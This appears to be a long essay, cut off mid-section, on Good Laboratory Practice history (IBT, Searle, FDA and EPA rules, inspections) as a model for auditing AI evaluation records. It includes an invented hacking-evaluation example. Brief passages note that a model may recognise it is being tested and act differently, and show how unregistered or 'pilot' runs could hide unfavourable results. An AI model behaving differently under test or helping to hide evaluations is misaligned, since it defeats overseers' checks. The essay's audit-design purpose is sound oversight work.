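# Good Laboratory Practice and FDA inspections as precedents for auditing AI evaluation records

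## How regulators came to rely on tests run by the companies they regulate

Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) is a set of binding rules on how laboratories plan, run, record, report and archive non-clinical safety studies, which are done on animals or cells rather than patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its GLP rule in 1978, after its inspectors found that some of the studies behind products on sale were careless and others partly invented. Such rules matter because regulators of drugs and chemicals do little testing of their own. The company seeking approval for a product, called the sponsor, pays for the safety studies and either runs them itself or hires a contract laboratory. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, recorded that FDA officials told the drug company G.D. Searle which scientific results it would have to submit for the sweetener aspartame, and that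 Searle submitted a petition in February 1973 with summaries of its animal and human studies.

The company that gains from a good result runs the test, and the official who has to judge the result sees a report. GLP leaves this arrangement in place but requires the tester to keep the raw data, the original records from which someone else could reconstruct the study. Officials then inspect those records.

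Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also test their own products. An AI evaluation is a set of questions, tasks or simulated situations, with a rule for scoring what the model does. Some measure ordinary skills such as programming, while others test for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, or bad conduct, such as deceiving the user. The developer publishes the scores, usually in a system card, a long document released with the model. Outsiders run tests too, but readers must rely on the developer's account for many of the results in a system card.

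A test score is hard to interpret without knowing how the test was run. If a developer reports that a model solved 12 of 100 hacking exercises, that number depends on the version of the model, how many attempts it had, whether anyone excluded runs in which a server crashed, and the tools, prompts, budget and software around the model. With other choices, the same model might have solved 5 exercises, or 30. The evaluation record is everything an outsider would need to reconstruct the test, including the model version, the prompts and settings, transcripts of what the model wrote and did, the scores, the exclusions and any changes made along the way. The developer keeps this record and gives the public a summary.

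### Four ways to check someone else's test

Officials who doubt a report can respond in several quite different ways. The examples here all come from one contract laboratory, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) of Northbrook, Illinois.

An *inspection* is a visit by officials to check how a site works and keeps its records. In the last week of June 1976, two FDA scientists, Adrian Gross and Manfred Hein, went to IBT with an investigator from the agency's Chicago office. They found that original records were missing, pathology work was careless and the identity of animals was in doubt, according to testimony in the U.S. Senate's *Preclinical and Clinical Testing by the Pharmaceutical Industry, 1977* (1977).

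A *study audit* checks one study's report against its raw data. The FDA audited IBT's long-term animal study of the drug isoprinosine. Gross told the U.S. Senate that the report understated the number of tumours and was "replete with false information", though the FDA's Bureau of Drugs had not yet reached a final view. The agency also distinguished between checking procedures and checking data in patient trials. Donald Kennedy, who became FDA commissioner in 1977, explained in the U.S. Senate's *Preclinical and Clinical Testing by the Pharmaceutical Industry, 1978* that "surveillance" inspections measured whether people followed procedure. In a data audit, an investigator went to a doctor's office to check the case reports the doctor had sent to the sponsor.

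A *reanalysis* is a new calculation that an outsider makes from the original data, without running a new test. In August 1976 Syntex, which sold the arthritis drug naproxen, brought the FDA three volumes of material that included a reconstruction of IBT's rat study of the drug. This was close to a reanalysis, but Syntex was the study's sponsor, not an outsider. The FDA's reviewers found nothing in the reconstruction that changed their minds.

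In a *rerun*, someone other than the original tester performs the test itself again. The Bureau of Drugs decided that the naproxen study needed repeating. A repeat had begun by March 1977, with data due in late 1978.

The counterparts for an AI evaluation would be visiting the developer's testing team, comparing the published scores with the transcripts, having an outsider rescore those transcripts, and running the test on the model again. The first three depend on the developer having kept a record. A rerun requires access to the right version of the model and enough detail to rebuild the test setup. Many AI evaluations take only hours or days to repeat, whereas repeating a rat study took toxicologists most of two years.

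### Industrial Bio-Test

IBT carried out about 22,000 toxicology studies for scores of companies, or 35 to 40 percent of all tests done in private U.S. laboratories. Keith Schneider, a freelance journalist who investigated the firm, reported that nearly half of its studies were used to support federal product registrations.

Much of what is publicly known about IBT and its largest client, the chemical company Monsanto, comes from internal papers that emerged in lawsuits. Two historians have since written about these papers, and both have served as expert witnesses against Monsanto, for the City of Seattle, the State of Washington and private plaintiffs. The letters and depositions they quote are clear without their interpretation, but their account of Monsanto's motives deserves more caution.

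Monsanto hired IBT in 1969 to run two-year studies of PCBs, industrial chemicals that scientists were then finding in fish, birds and people worldwide. Philip Smith, an assistant toxicologist at IBT, later testified that loose rats chewed the feet off caged animals. He also said that dead animals rotted until their tissues were useless for pathology, and that staff replaced them without recording it. Nobody had weighed the rats for some intervals, so Smith plotted the body weights he could find and Paul Wright, who ran the rat section, filled in the rest. Smith said he watched Wright make up numbers "out of his head". Wright had come to IBT from Monsanto and returned there in late 1972.

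In 1975 IBT's president, Joseph Calandra, sent Monsanto a draft report that described one of the PCBs as "slightly tumorigenic". George Levinskas, who managed toxicology at Monsanto, asked him to change this to "does not appear to be carcinogenic", and Calandra did. An auditor can detect invented body weights by looking for the weighing sheets and finding none. But the tumour counts under a softened conclusion may match the raw data perfectly, so the problem would have to be caught by a scientist who re-examines the data or at least reads the earlier draft.

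The FDA began investigating IBT in 1976, after noticing inconsistent data in one of the laboratory's studies. In June it inspected the only long-term cancer study of naproxen, a drug it had approved that March. IBT had not given Syntex, the drug's maker, the full number of tumours, so the FDA had not received it either. The next case involved TCC, an antibacterial agent in soaps such as Dial, Safeguard and Zest. An FDA advisory panel had used IBT's interim reports to estimate that people's exposure to TCC was 500 to 1,000 times below the harmful level. Gross testified that when reviewers looked at the raw data behind the final report, they could not work out how many animals had been in the study.

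The FDA then asked IBT for a list of everything else it had tested, but learned that it could not compel IBT to provide one. On its lawyers' advice, IBT would disclose only studies that its clients had already submitted to the government, so it contacted the clients one by one. In January and February 1977, its counsel sent seven letters naming drug studies for about 15 firms. Sherwin Gardner, the acting commissioner, replied that the FDA still had no idea what fraction of IBT's studies these were. Senator Edward Kennedy, who chaired the hearing, offered to issue a subpoena. The problem can arise without fraud, because a regulator does not know to ask about a study that a sponsor pays for and never submits. GLP later required laboratories to keep a list of their studies, called the master schedule.

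The criminal case was narrower than the scandal, and PCBs were not in it. *United States of America vs. Joseph C. Calandra*, the indictment that a grand jury returned in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois in 1981, dealt with TCC, naproxen and two crop chemicals that IBT had tested on mice for the firm Chemagro. Its charges are mostly about plain facts:

- The TCC report gave 24 months as the length of the study, although many of the rats had spent far less time on it. It counted 480 animals when there had been substantially more, and presented 250 of the extra ones as a separate research group when they had really served as a stock of spare animals and tissues.
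- The same report hid the view of IBT's own pathologist, and of another whom Monsanto had hired, that even the lowest dose had toxic effects.
- The naproxen report contained blood and urine values from tests that nobody had run.
- The Chemagro reports gave 18 months for studies that had lasted 14, and described a control group that had never existed.

IBT audited the Chemagro studies itself in April 1976 and documented that they were false. The indictment also alleges that the defendants withheld that audit from Chemagro until July 1977. The audit found the problem, but IBT had put nobody in a position to tell the client.

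The trial opened in April 1983 and ended that year with fraud convictions and jail sentences for Wright and two other toxicology managers, Moreno Keplinger and James Plank. Calandra was not convicted.

It is still unclear how much IBT's clients knew. The indictment describes a scheme to defraud clients as well as the government. Yet government inspectors who reviewed IBT's study of a Monsanto herbicide in 1978 reported "strong evidence" that the client had known of inaccuracies in the final report. Monsanto had promoted Wright in 1977, the same year IBT's president told Monsanto executives that he guessed the problems in their rat studies amounted to fraud. The company maintained that Wright was innocent and later paid $1.4 million for his defence. If IBT deceived its clients, then a sponsor that checks its contractor properly is a real safeguard. But if sponsors would rather not know about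 problems, someone from outside has to inspect the work.

Finding the false records did not take the products off the market. Naproxen was still on sale in March 1977 because the law gave the company a hearing first. Richard Crout, director of the Bureau of Drugs, told the U.S. Senate that doubt about safety is enough to block a drug before approval, but that afterwards the burden shifts to the agency. He stressed that the FDA's case against naproxen was that the application contained untrue statements, not that the drug was unsafe. When the senator asked whether the drug caused cancer, Gross answered that the agency had no evidence that it did, but did not know that it didn't. An audit that discredits a study can do little more than remove the reason for believing the product safe, which does not show that the product is dangerous.

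### Searle, and a dispute about what errors mean

IBT was an extreme case. The FDA's findings at Searle, which did much of its animal testing in-house, are a better guide to what officials usually argue about. *Competitive Problems in the Drug Industry* (Lemke, 1979), a report for Congress, describes them. In the raw data on the drug Flagyl, inspectors found notes on animals that had died before the dates on which the report recorded them as feeding. On Aldactone, a drug for high blood pressure and other conditions, Searle and an outside laboratory had both concluded there was no cancer problem. Gross thought the same study was too badly designed and executed to support any conclusion of safety, but that it still gave conclusive signs that the drug caused tumours. Nobody had entered the treated animals' malignant mammary tumours into the computer.

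An FDA task force reported "a pattern of conduct which compromises the scientific integrity of the studies", though it conceded that any single discrepancy might mean little. Searle replied that the task force had based sweeping statements on isolated and mostly insignificant errors. The company attributed the missing tumour data to a computer error that it had corrected elsewhere, and other changes to a pathologist's re-examination of the slides. It admitted some technical errors, such as weighing the food with its container on some occasions but not others.

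Lemke did not decide between them, and the courts never had to. Richard Merrill, the FDA's chief counsel at the time, recalled the episode in an interview for the FDA's *History of the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2004). His staff suspected fraud but could not prove it, so he sent the US attorney in Chicago a long letter asking him to finish the investigation with subpoena powers the FDA lacked. No prosecution followed, and Merrill thought it was a close call.

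Alexander Schmidt, the FDA commissioner until late 1976, believed that sloppy science was more common than fraudulent science. He said in 1975 that he did not know how far the problem extended, and a year later that it was more widespread than he would have guessed. It was not confined to two firms. Inspectors found that another contract laboratory, Biometric Testing, had twice sent sponsors pathology reports on 70 animals from an unrelated study, presented as results for the sponsors' own drugs.

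### The rule of 1978

The dates only partly support the common description of GLP as the government's answer to IBT. The FDA proposed the rule on 19 November 1976, less than five months after Gross and Hein's visit and well before anyone knew the extent of the fraud. FDA (1984) says the agency acted because its inspections of toxicology laboratories had found problems in the conduct of some studies. Merrill's interview traces GLP mainly to the Searle inquiry and to the joint task force that the FDA then formed with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had been relying on IBT for pesticide data. GLP was therefore aimed as much at ordinary sloppiness as at crime, which helps to explain why so much of it concerns routine paperwork.

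The final rule appeared on 22 December 1978 and took effect on 20 June 1979. The FDA's *1981 Questions & Answers* (1981) collects replies to the many questions received since then. The EPA adopted parallel standards and amended them in August 1989. These standards cover even small details, such as whether a company had to keep the 782 petri dishes and 362 slides it was storing from three tests, a question EPA (2014) addresses in its answer to a letter of January 1991. The principles spread abroad through the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, which attached them to a 1981 decision on members accepting one another's data.

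### Why the government did not take over the testing

Another remedy proposed throughout was to take the tests away from the companies. Senator Gaylord Nelson had pressed for this since the late 1960s, arguing that even a conscientious firm will emphasize the good news about its drug when it has money at stake.

In May 1977, a review panel appointed by the FDA's parent department made the fullest official argument against handing all animal studies to independent testers. The panel did not think deliberate falsification was pervasive, but it thought all company data were open to at least an unconscious bias. It considered animal studies the most vulnerable, since they attracted less scrutiny from other scientists than trials on patients, which tend to be published in journals. Even so, it preferred to have independent contractors spot-check a sample of animal tests and verify the results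 that looked questionable. The panel reasoned that animal work is closely tied to the invention of a drug, so handing all of it to a third party might stifle innovation. It also counted on companies' interest in accurate information, on professional ethics and on fear of prosecution. For trials on patients, however, it thought independent testing was a good idea.

Others objected on practical grounds. Franz Ingelfinger, a physician who testified in 1968, granted that a central testing agency would reduce bias, but he expected delay and expense and doubted that it could keep sponsors and testers anonymous to each other. Politics also mattered. By 1979, Lemke wrote, the loudest complaint about drug regulation was that approvals took too long, and a government takeover of testing would not obviously have solved that problem.

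The critics doubted that better supervision would be enough. Sidney Wolfe, who directed the consumer organisation Public Citizen Health Research Group, believed that testing was the main problem with how companies developed drugs, and that companies should therefore no longer do it. Testers who did not depend on the companies would have no reason to please them. Dale Console, another witness before Nelson's subcommittee, wanted a central agency, funded by both government and industry, to choose qualified investigators and act as an intermediary between them and the sponsor.

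Record-keeping rules do less to address a complaint from Paul Lowinger, who tested drugs on patients. He said that he had written 27 reports for drug companies, all showing some toxicity, and that the companies had passed the data from only nine of them to the FDA. The FDA replied, in part, that before 1962 the law had not required companies to tell it of every investigation. But even if Lowinger's records had been flawless, the agency would still have been missing the data from two-thirds of his reports.

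In March 1979, three months before GLP took effect, Nelson introduced a bill to set up a National Drug Testing and Evaluation Center inside the FDA, which would have made the government responsible for both testing drugs and judging the results. Edward Kennedy's larger reform bill, which followed in May, proposed a research centre with a more limited role, but neither bill became law.

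## The record-keeping rules, applied to an AI evaluation

Because companies kept the job of testing their own products, regulators came to depend on how well those companies recorded the tests. The 1978 rule became Part 58 of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, and the FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (1987) gives its text after the main revision. *Regulation of animal care and research*, an article on the original rule, reports that a limited series of FDA inspections in 1975 found careless experiments, badly trained staff, unreviewed data, data missing from reports, and sponsors that had never checked the figures in their contractors' final reports. Most of the duties in Part 58 make such failures easier to see.

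### Before the first dose

The laboratory first writes a protocol, a plan that states the study's purpose and all its methods. It includes the number of animals, the doses, the type and frequency of measurements, the precautions against bias, the proposed statistics and the records to keep. The sponsor approves the plan, and the study officially starts on the day the study director signs it. If the plan changes later, the study director must write down each change and the reason for it, then sign and date the record.

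A protocol lets an auditor notice that work is missing. The Cancer Letter, a newsletter, reported on a rat study of Aldactone that Hazleton Laboratories ran for Searle, the drug's maker. The protocol required a microscopic examination of animals with visible lesions, but some of those animals never had one. A reader of the final report could easily miss this, because tumours in unexamined tissue would not appear in it. An auditor can also use the protocol to detect that someone changed the plan after seeing early results, for example by dropping a measurement that was going badly.

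Before a study begins, management names one person as study director, who is responsible for the study's technical conduct and for its interpretation, records and report. One commenter on the FDA's 1984 proposal to revise the rule wanted to reduce the role to coordination. The FDA refused in *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations* (1987), its explanation of the revised rule, because its inspectors had learned that without one person in charge, staff could receive conflicting instructions and carry out the protocol wrongly. The study director must make sure that others verify the data, but does not have to watch every measurement. Under GLP, an auditor with questions about body weights like those IBT invented would at least know whom to ask.

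The laboratory also has to prove what it tested. The laboratory or the sponsor determines the identity, strength, purity and composition of each batch of the substance, and checks that the substance is stable. If staff mix it into feed, they measure its concentration and check that it is evenly mixed. They record the date and quantity of every batch they receive or hand out, and the laboratory keeps a reserve sample for studies longer than four weeks. These checks reveal when a study has tested the wrong thing, such as a batch that had lost its strength, or feed in which the drug had clumped so that some rats ate hardly any of it.

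Routine work follows standard operating procedures, written instructions for tasks such as caring for animals, calibrating equipment and handling animals found dead. If staff depart from a procedure during a study, the study director must authorise the deviation and document it in the raw data. The laboratory keeps every old version with its dates, so an auditor can tell which instructions applied on a given day. Comparing the weighing sheets with a written procedure might have revealed Searle's inconsistent weighing of the animals' food, which calibrating the scale would not have done.

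### While the study runs

Staff must record raw data promptly, in ink, with a date and a signature or initials. Anyone who corrects an entry must leave the original readable and add the reason, the date and a signature. If a technician changes a rat's weight from 312 grams to 321, an auditor can see both numbers and judge whether the stated reason, "digits transposed", is believable. The auditor can also check whether a study's corrections all favour the product. The rules also make invented data harder to pass off, because a forger needs a dated sheet for every day someone supposedly weighed the animals.

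The FDA has had to clarify what counts as raw data. It told laboratories in 1981 that they could throw away cage cards showing only details such as the animal's number and the study dates, but that once somebody wrote an original observation on a card, they had to keep all the cards. Some commenters on the 1984 proposal wanted a computer file to count as raw data if staff had typed it in from handwritten sheets and verified it. The FDA refused in 1987 because the typists often did not know how colleagues had collected the data and might not understand the notes beside the figures.

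The agency accepted the loss of a pathologist's interim notes. It decided they are not raw data, because pathologists often change them as they refine a diagnosis, and a second pathologist can always go back to the tissue slides. Rereading the slides can catch a wrong diagnosis, but it may not show how the diagnosis changed or who asked for the change. The FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations Management Briefings* (1979) also said that companies did not have to keep draft reports, though the agency might audit any that survived. A laboratory could therefore discard a draft like the one that IBT softened for Monsanto. The OECD has since narrowed this gap for peer review, in which another pathologist rereads the slides. It says laboratories should keep correspondence with the sponsor and the reviewing pathologist about how to interpret the slides, including preliminary views.

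A quality assurance unit checks the work. Its members must be entirely separate from the people running that study, but they need not be full-time inspectors. The FDA knew that small laboratories could not afford a permanent unit, so it lets a trained scientist who works on one study check another. The unit must inspect every study at least once while it is under way. Until 1987 it had to inspect long studies every three months, but the FDA dropped the fixed schedule after finding that toxicology testing was much better than the agency had expected in 1976.

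The unit looks for unauthorised deviations, reports problems to the study director and management, and compares the final report with the raw data, but it does not judge the science. When a quality assurance worker with no training in pathology asked how to audit pathology findings, the FDA answered that the worker was expected only to check that staff had followed the rules and that the report matched the data.

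The unit's signed statement in the final report gives the dates of its inspections and the dates it reported its findings, but it doesn't tell the client what the unit found. FDA inspectors do not normally see the findings either, an exemption meant to keep internal criticism frank. The OECD lets national inspectors see the unit's reports occasionally, to confirm that the unit works and that management acts on them, but warns inspectors not to use the reports as an easy way to find a laboratory's faults. Such a unit at IBT would not have helped Chemagro, because it would have reported to management, who already knew that the data were false.

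### The report and the archive

The study director, who signs the final report, is responsible for telling the client. The report must describe every circumstance that may have affected the quality or integrity of the data, along with the methods, the calculations and any changes to the protocol. It must also include the signed report of each scientist who took part. This last requirement addresses one of the charges in the IBT indictment, that the laboratory hid its own pathologist's view of TCC. To do the same under GLP, a study director would have to omit or falsify a document that an auditor knows to look for.

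To correct a finished report, the study director issues a signed amendment that identifies the passage and gives the reason. In answers posted in August 2026, the OECD added that an amendment should show both the original and the changed section, and that quality assurance staff should inspect it as they would the report itself.

The laboratory then archives the raw data, protocol, specimens and report under a named person who controls entry and keeps an index. The retention periods are short. Part 58 requires the laboratory to keep the records of a study supporting a marketing application until two years after the FDA approves the product or five years after the sponsor submits the results, whichever comes first. If approval comes one year after submission, the laboratory may discard the records two years after approval unless another regulation requires longer storage, though the product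 may stay on sale for decades. If the results never go to the FDA, the laboratory must keep the records for only two years after the study ends. If the laboratory goes out of business, its records pass to the sponsor, which has the most to lose if they reveal a problem.

These rules are expensive to follow. In 1979 the president of a large contract laboratory put the price of a long-term rat study at close to $250,000, up from about $80,000 three years earlier, and blamed GLP for half the increase. The FDA repeated that figure without making its own estimate, and the laboratory president had an obvious interest in the answer.

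### Records on computers

Part 58 already applied its rule on corrections to automated instruments, but the general conditions for electronic records came with Part 11 of the same title, in force since August 1997. A company replacing paper records must validate its system, which means testing and documenting that the software does what it should, and must limit who can use it. It also needs an audit trail, a computer-generated log that shows who entered, changed or deleted something and when, and that preserves the earlier value. An electronic signature must show the signer's name, the time and the meaning of the signature, such as approval or review, and must be linked to its record so that nobody can move it to another. In 2003 the FDA announced that it would not normally enforce some of Part 11's requirements on validation, audit trails and retention, though companies still had to obey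 underlying rules such as Part 58.

Inspectors often sum up these requirements as ALCOA, an acronym that came from the FDA in the 1990s. Data should be attributable to a person or instrument, legible, contemporaneous with the event, original, and accurate. The OECD's 2021 advice on data integrity uses the same criteria and adds that data should be complete, consistent, enduring and available. An auditor can check most of these from the record alone. Accuracy is harder to check, because a technician can misread a scale and still record the wrong weight immediately, legibly and under the right name.

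A system administrator may have unlimited power over the records, so the OECD also says the laboratory must assess and control that risk. Archived files need locks that reveal any alteration or deletion. The laboratory may store its data with a cloud company outside the GLP system if management has verified that company's quality controls. Under the OECD's August 2026 answer on databases, which bears most closely on AI, a laboratory should be able to trace any processed figure back to the raw data and reconstruct every step between them. The score in an AI developer's system card has usually passed through several programs, which run the model, grade its answers, remove failed attempts and calculate an average. A mistake in any of them can change the score without altering a transcript.

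An audit trail covers only what reaches the system. If someone runs a test twice and enters only the second result, the trail will show no sign of the first run.

### The 2016 proposal

Part 58 was written for one laboratory with paper notebooks. By the 2010s, several firms often shared a single study, and the FDA wanted to make clearer who was responsible for what. The FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (2016) proposed a "GLP Quality System", under which management would have to set up, maintain and periodically assess the whole arrangement for producing reliable studies, instead of mainly supplying staff and reacting to problems. The agency said it was relying on management because limited resources and competing priorities restricted the number of its own inspections.

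The FDA put the cost at about $52 million a year, within a range of $34 million to $69 million, and said it could not quantify the benefits. Industry groups had also asked the agency to stop requiring the quality assurance unit to maintain the master schedule and copies of protocols, and the FDA agreed that the requirement needed updating. The OECD's principles already make management responsible for the master schedule.

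The comment period closed in January 2017 with 78 commenters, according to slides from the FDA (2017). Brennan (2017) reported in *Pharma Companies Take Issue With FDA Proposal to Overhaul Nonclinical Study Regulations* that a group of more than 170 drug companies, including Pfizer and Novartis, criticised the proposal and asked for clarification. Almost ten years later, the FDA had not put the proposal into force. HHS's *Regulatory Agenda* (2025), the list of planned rules from the FDA's parent department, includes a rule of the same name among the FDA's long-term actions, a category for work with no decision expected within a year. In June 2026, the eCFR's *Title 21*, the government's continuously updated edition of the regulations, still had the old wording on which studies Part 58 covers. Copying GLP for AI would therefore mean copying a rule that the FDA has considered incomplete since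 at least 2010, when it asked for comments on requiring a full quality system.

### An invented example: 12 successes in 200 attempts

In this invented example, a developer tests whether its new model can break into a simulated company network without human help. The system card reports that the model succeeded in 12 of 200 attempts, or 6 percent. The developer's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards at 10 percent, so it releases the model with its ordinary safeguards.

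Chance alone makes this result less comfortable than it looks. If the attempts were independent, a 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 3.5 to 10.2 percent. The reader also needs to know what happened behind the two numbers. No law holds AI developers to GLP, though some AI laws now require them to document their tests. If GLP did apply, the developer would need roughly these records:

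| GLP duty | Record for this evaluation | Does the duty carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | A plan signed before the first attempt, with the tasks, number of attempts, definition of success and rules for exclusions | Directly |
| Study director | One named person who signs the plan and the report | Directly |
| Proof of what was tested | A hash of the model checkpoint, the system prompt, sampling settings and any safety filters | With changes |
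| Standard procedures and equipment | Frozen prompts and grader, the code and budget of the test setup, and checks on the grader's accuracy | With changes |
| Raw data | Complete transcripts of every attempt, including the model's commands and the network's responses | Directly |
| Signed corrections | Each changed score beside the original, with a reason, name and time | Directly |
| Deviations | Every excluded or repeated attempt, with the reason | Directly |
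| Quality assurance statement | Dates on which staff outside the project checked the test and reported their findings | With changes |
| Final report | Methods, exclusions, results, known problems and the signed views of the experts involved | Directly |
| Archive | The checkpoint, code, transcripts and report, under a named archivist | With changes |
| Master schedule | Every evaluation started on the model, with its purpose, dates and status | With changes |
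| Animal housing, feed and disease control | None | No counterpart |

The record of exclusions could matter more than any other. Suppose the developer actually started 230 attempts and left out 30 because a server crashed. The transcripts might show that in 9 of those 30, the model had broken into the network before the crash. Counting every attempt would then give 21 successes in 230, or 9.1 percent. Leaving out crashed attempts may be reasonable, but the developer should have specified in the protocol how to treat a success that came before a crash. If the record listed the exclusions without their transcripts, the reader would have to trust the developer's account of them.

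A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single number in a model's weights will almost certainly change the string, so a hash identifies a checkpoint more exactly than a chemical analysis identifies a drug. But it identifies only the weights. The record has to describe the whole system, because the same weights may do much better with more time to reason or much worse behind a filter that blocks hacking requests. The hash also doesn't show that customers are getting the model the developer tested. People who use the model over the internet cannot calculate its hash, so someone with access to the developer's servers would have to make the comparison. If the developer trained the model further after the test, the hashes would differ, but the difference would not show whether the extra training had made the model more dangerous.

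The record should show how accurate the grader is as well as which version was used. In a simple exercise, a program can check whether the model has retrieved a secret file, but in a messier one, another AI model may have to read the transcript and judge whether the attempt succeeded. If that grader missed a third of the real successes, the 12 reported successes would correspond to 18 real ones, or 9 percent. The nearest equivalents in GLP are calibrating instruments and validating laboratory methods. The OECD lets a study begin before every method has been validated, but expects full validation before anyone treats the results as valid. To validate the grader, people would score a sample of transcripts and record how often they disagreed with it. An outsider could also rescore the stored transcripts later, much as a second pathologist rereads slides.

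Quality assurance would have to work faster, because a rat study can take two years and a 200-attempt evaluation may finish overnight. Some commenters on the FDA's 1984 proposal asked to skip inspections of short studies that the same staff repeatedly performed. The FDA refused in 1987 and required at least one inspection of each study in progress, however short. It did let laboratories use one "umbrella" protocol for a group of related tests. An AI developer could do the same for a set of evaluations that it repeats on each new checkpoint. The quality assurance staff could check the shared code thoroughly, then briefly check each run.

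GLP restricts entry to the archive partly to prevent tampering, but an AI archive must also guard against theft and leaks. Transcripts of successful break-ins could help criminals, and anyone who stole a checkpoint would have the product itself. A retention period that starts at approval makes little sense for AI, since a dangerous ability may come to light only after the model has been in use for some time. It would be safer to keep the records for as long as anyone can use the model and for some years afterwards, which could mean indefinitely if the developer publishes the weights.

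AI evaluation records also need some entries that GLP studies did not. Unlike a laboratory rat, a model may have seen the test questions in its training data, or may recognise that it is being tested and act differently. The record should therefore include any search for leaked questions and any passage in which the model remarks on being tested. It should also show how hard the developer tried to bring out the ability being tested. Under GLP, a developer would have to disclose that it gave the model ten minutes and no tools, but would not have to run a better test.

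### Evaluations that never reach a report

The published figure could mislead even if the records of all 200 attempts were in perfect order. Suppose the model's true success rate were 10 percent. A single evaluation of 200 attempts would then produce 12 or fewer successes only about 3 percent of the time. If the developer ran ten such evaluations, the chance that at least one came out that low would be about 28 percent. The developer could publish only that one, and a study audit would find that the report matched its transcripts.

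The master schedule is meant to address this problem as well as to help the laboratory plan its workload. It lists every study under GLP by the substance tested, with the test system, type, starting date, current status, sponsor and study director. A contract laboratory may replace the sponsor's name with a code, but must reveal the name to the FDA on request. Because the FDA treats the schedule as raw data, a laboratory cannot tidy it up afterwards. The FDA had no such list when it investigated IBT, but an inspector can now look up a product, find five studies of it and ask why the sponsor submitted four.

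A study that is stopped early stays on the master schedule. The OECD requires an amendment to the study plan explaining the decision, and an updated entry in the schedule. Some national authorities also expect a summary of the main findings up to that point. An AI developer that abandoned an evaluation after 60 attempts because the model was succeeding too often would need to keep similar records.

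The schedule has gaps, though, that an AI developer could exploit. A study has to be listed only if it is meant to support an application to the FDA. The FDA let laboratories keep a separate list of those studies and exempted preliminary ones if they carried a label such as "range-finding" or "preliminary pilot study", although sponsors must still submit the exempt studies with the application. AI teams run a great many pilots, mostly to fix broken code or unclear instructions, and it would be easy to decide afterwards that a worrying result had come from a pilot. A useful schedule would list the pilots too and require them to be labelled before the run starts. The FDA's list also stays at the laboratory, so if a sponsor spreads its studies across four laboratories, an inspector who visits one will see only some of them.

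Under European food law, the regulator keeps the list of studies. Regulation (EU) 2019/1381 has applied since 27 March 2021 to products such as pesticides and food additives, which the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses largely from companies' own studies. Before a study begins, the company must give EFSA the study's title, scope, laboratory, start date and planned completion date. Laboratories in the EU must also notify EFSA, so it can compare the two entries without visiting the company or the laboratory.

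The regulation also makes an application invalid if it relies on a study that was never notified or omits one that was, unless the company has a valid justification. The company can fix the omission and reapply, but EFSA then waits six months before it starts checking whether the new application is valid. For a company eager to sell its product, that delay may be a stronger deterrent than a critical inspection report. However, the duty to notify covers only studies meant to support an application, and EFSA publishes the notified details only after it receives the application. If a company abandons a product after a bad study, the public may never hear of the study.

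In the invented case, a similar system would require the developer to register each evaluation before the first attempt, and any outside tester to register it too. Nine evaluations would then be conspicuously missing from the system card. The cross-check is weaker for tests that the developer runs itself, because no second party has to register them. An unregistered AI evaluation may need one engineer and a night on the company's own computers, whereas a rat study needs animals, staff and months of work. An auditor would have to compare the list of registered evaluations with the developer's computing logs to find the unregistered one.

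## How inspectors audit a laboratory and a study

The FDA publishes the instructions its inspectors follow, so laboratories can read them before an inspection. The current version is *Good Laboratory Practice (Nonclinical Laboratories)* (Compliance Program 7348.808), revised in May 2025. Inspectors check how the laboratory works in general. They also audit at least one completed study, comparing its final report with the protocol, the raw data and the stored specimens.

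### Choosing the laboratory and the studies

The FDA aims to make a routine visit, called a *surveillance inspection*, about every two years to each laboratory that runs safety studies to support applications. A *directed inspection* has a particular purpose, such as checking a critical study in a pending application or following up a report of unreliable data. The FDA also uses directed inspections to return to laboratories with serious violations, usually within six months of their reply to a warning letter. It sometimes sends inspectors to verify a sponsor's audit of a suspect study.

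Inspectors normally arrive at commercial laboratories without notice. But according to the FDA's *Processes and Practices Applicable to Bioresearch Monitoring Inspections* (December 2025), which also covers trials on patients, the agency usually announces its visits so that the right people and records will be available. It may not do so if a warning could affect the inspection. The guidance leaves the details to each program, so visits to commercial laboratories presumably remain unannounced as a rule.

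Notice also gives a laboratory time to change its records. On 27 December 2024, the FDA announced a visit to a testing laboratory in Suzhou, China. The inspectors arrived on 6 January and found that someone had modified every study folder on the archivist's portable drive on or about the day before. According to the FDA's warning letter, *CCIC Huatongwei International Inspection Co., Ltd* (2025), staff explained that they had never archived any study protocols, so they added them before the inspectors came. They could have used the same ten days to remove files. The EPA, by contrast, encourages preparation. In *EPA Good Laboratory Practice Program Regulatory Update* (2026), EPA official Henry Armstead advised laboratories to tell sponsors which studies the agency would audit, collect the raw data and rehearse with a mock inspection.

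Inspectors begin with the master schedule. They take a copy covering the period since the last inspection or the past two years, or review the whole schedule if the FDA has never inspected the laboratory. If the laboratory has coded any entries, they ask for the key. The FDA names the studies to audit before a directed inspection, but it may leave some or all of the choice to the inspectors on a surveillance inspection. They favour recent studies that matter most for safety, such as those on cancer or reproduction. They also look for studies in several species and studies that used every part of the laboratory.

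Choosing important studies puts the effort where a mistake would do the most harm, but the sample isn't random. If inspectors find no errors in two important studies, they can't calculate an error rate for the other fifty, on which the laboratory may have taken less care. They also need special permission to audit a study done for another agency, such as the EPA, though they may look at one briefly to see how part of the laboratory is working.

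Inspectors then check several of the studies labelled "non-GLP" to see whether the label is correct. In a contract laboratory, they ask who decides which studies fall under GLP. An auditor of AI evaluations could likewise open a few runs labelled "pilot" or "debugging" to see whether they were really full tests of a dangerous ability.

The schedule may be incomplete. At the Suzhou laboratory, 14 of the 26 studies that the inspectors requested were missing from it, and nobody had updated it for three months. Two of the missing studies were under way during the inspection. An inspector can notice a missing study only by learning of it from another source, such as a sponsor's application or guinea pigs kept in a room at the laboratory.

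### Inside the laboratory

*GLP Compliance Program 7348.808* (2022), a set of slides by FDA biologist Erin McDowell, outlines the order of an inspection. Inspectors start with an opening meeting and a tour, then audit the study and interview managers, scientists and technicians. They meet the laboratory's staff at the end of each day to discuss progress and problems, and finish with a closing meeting.

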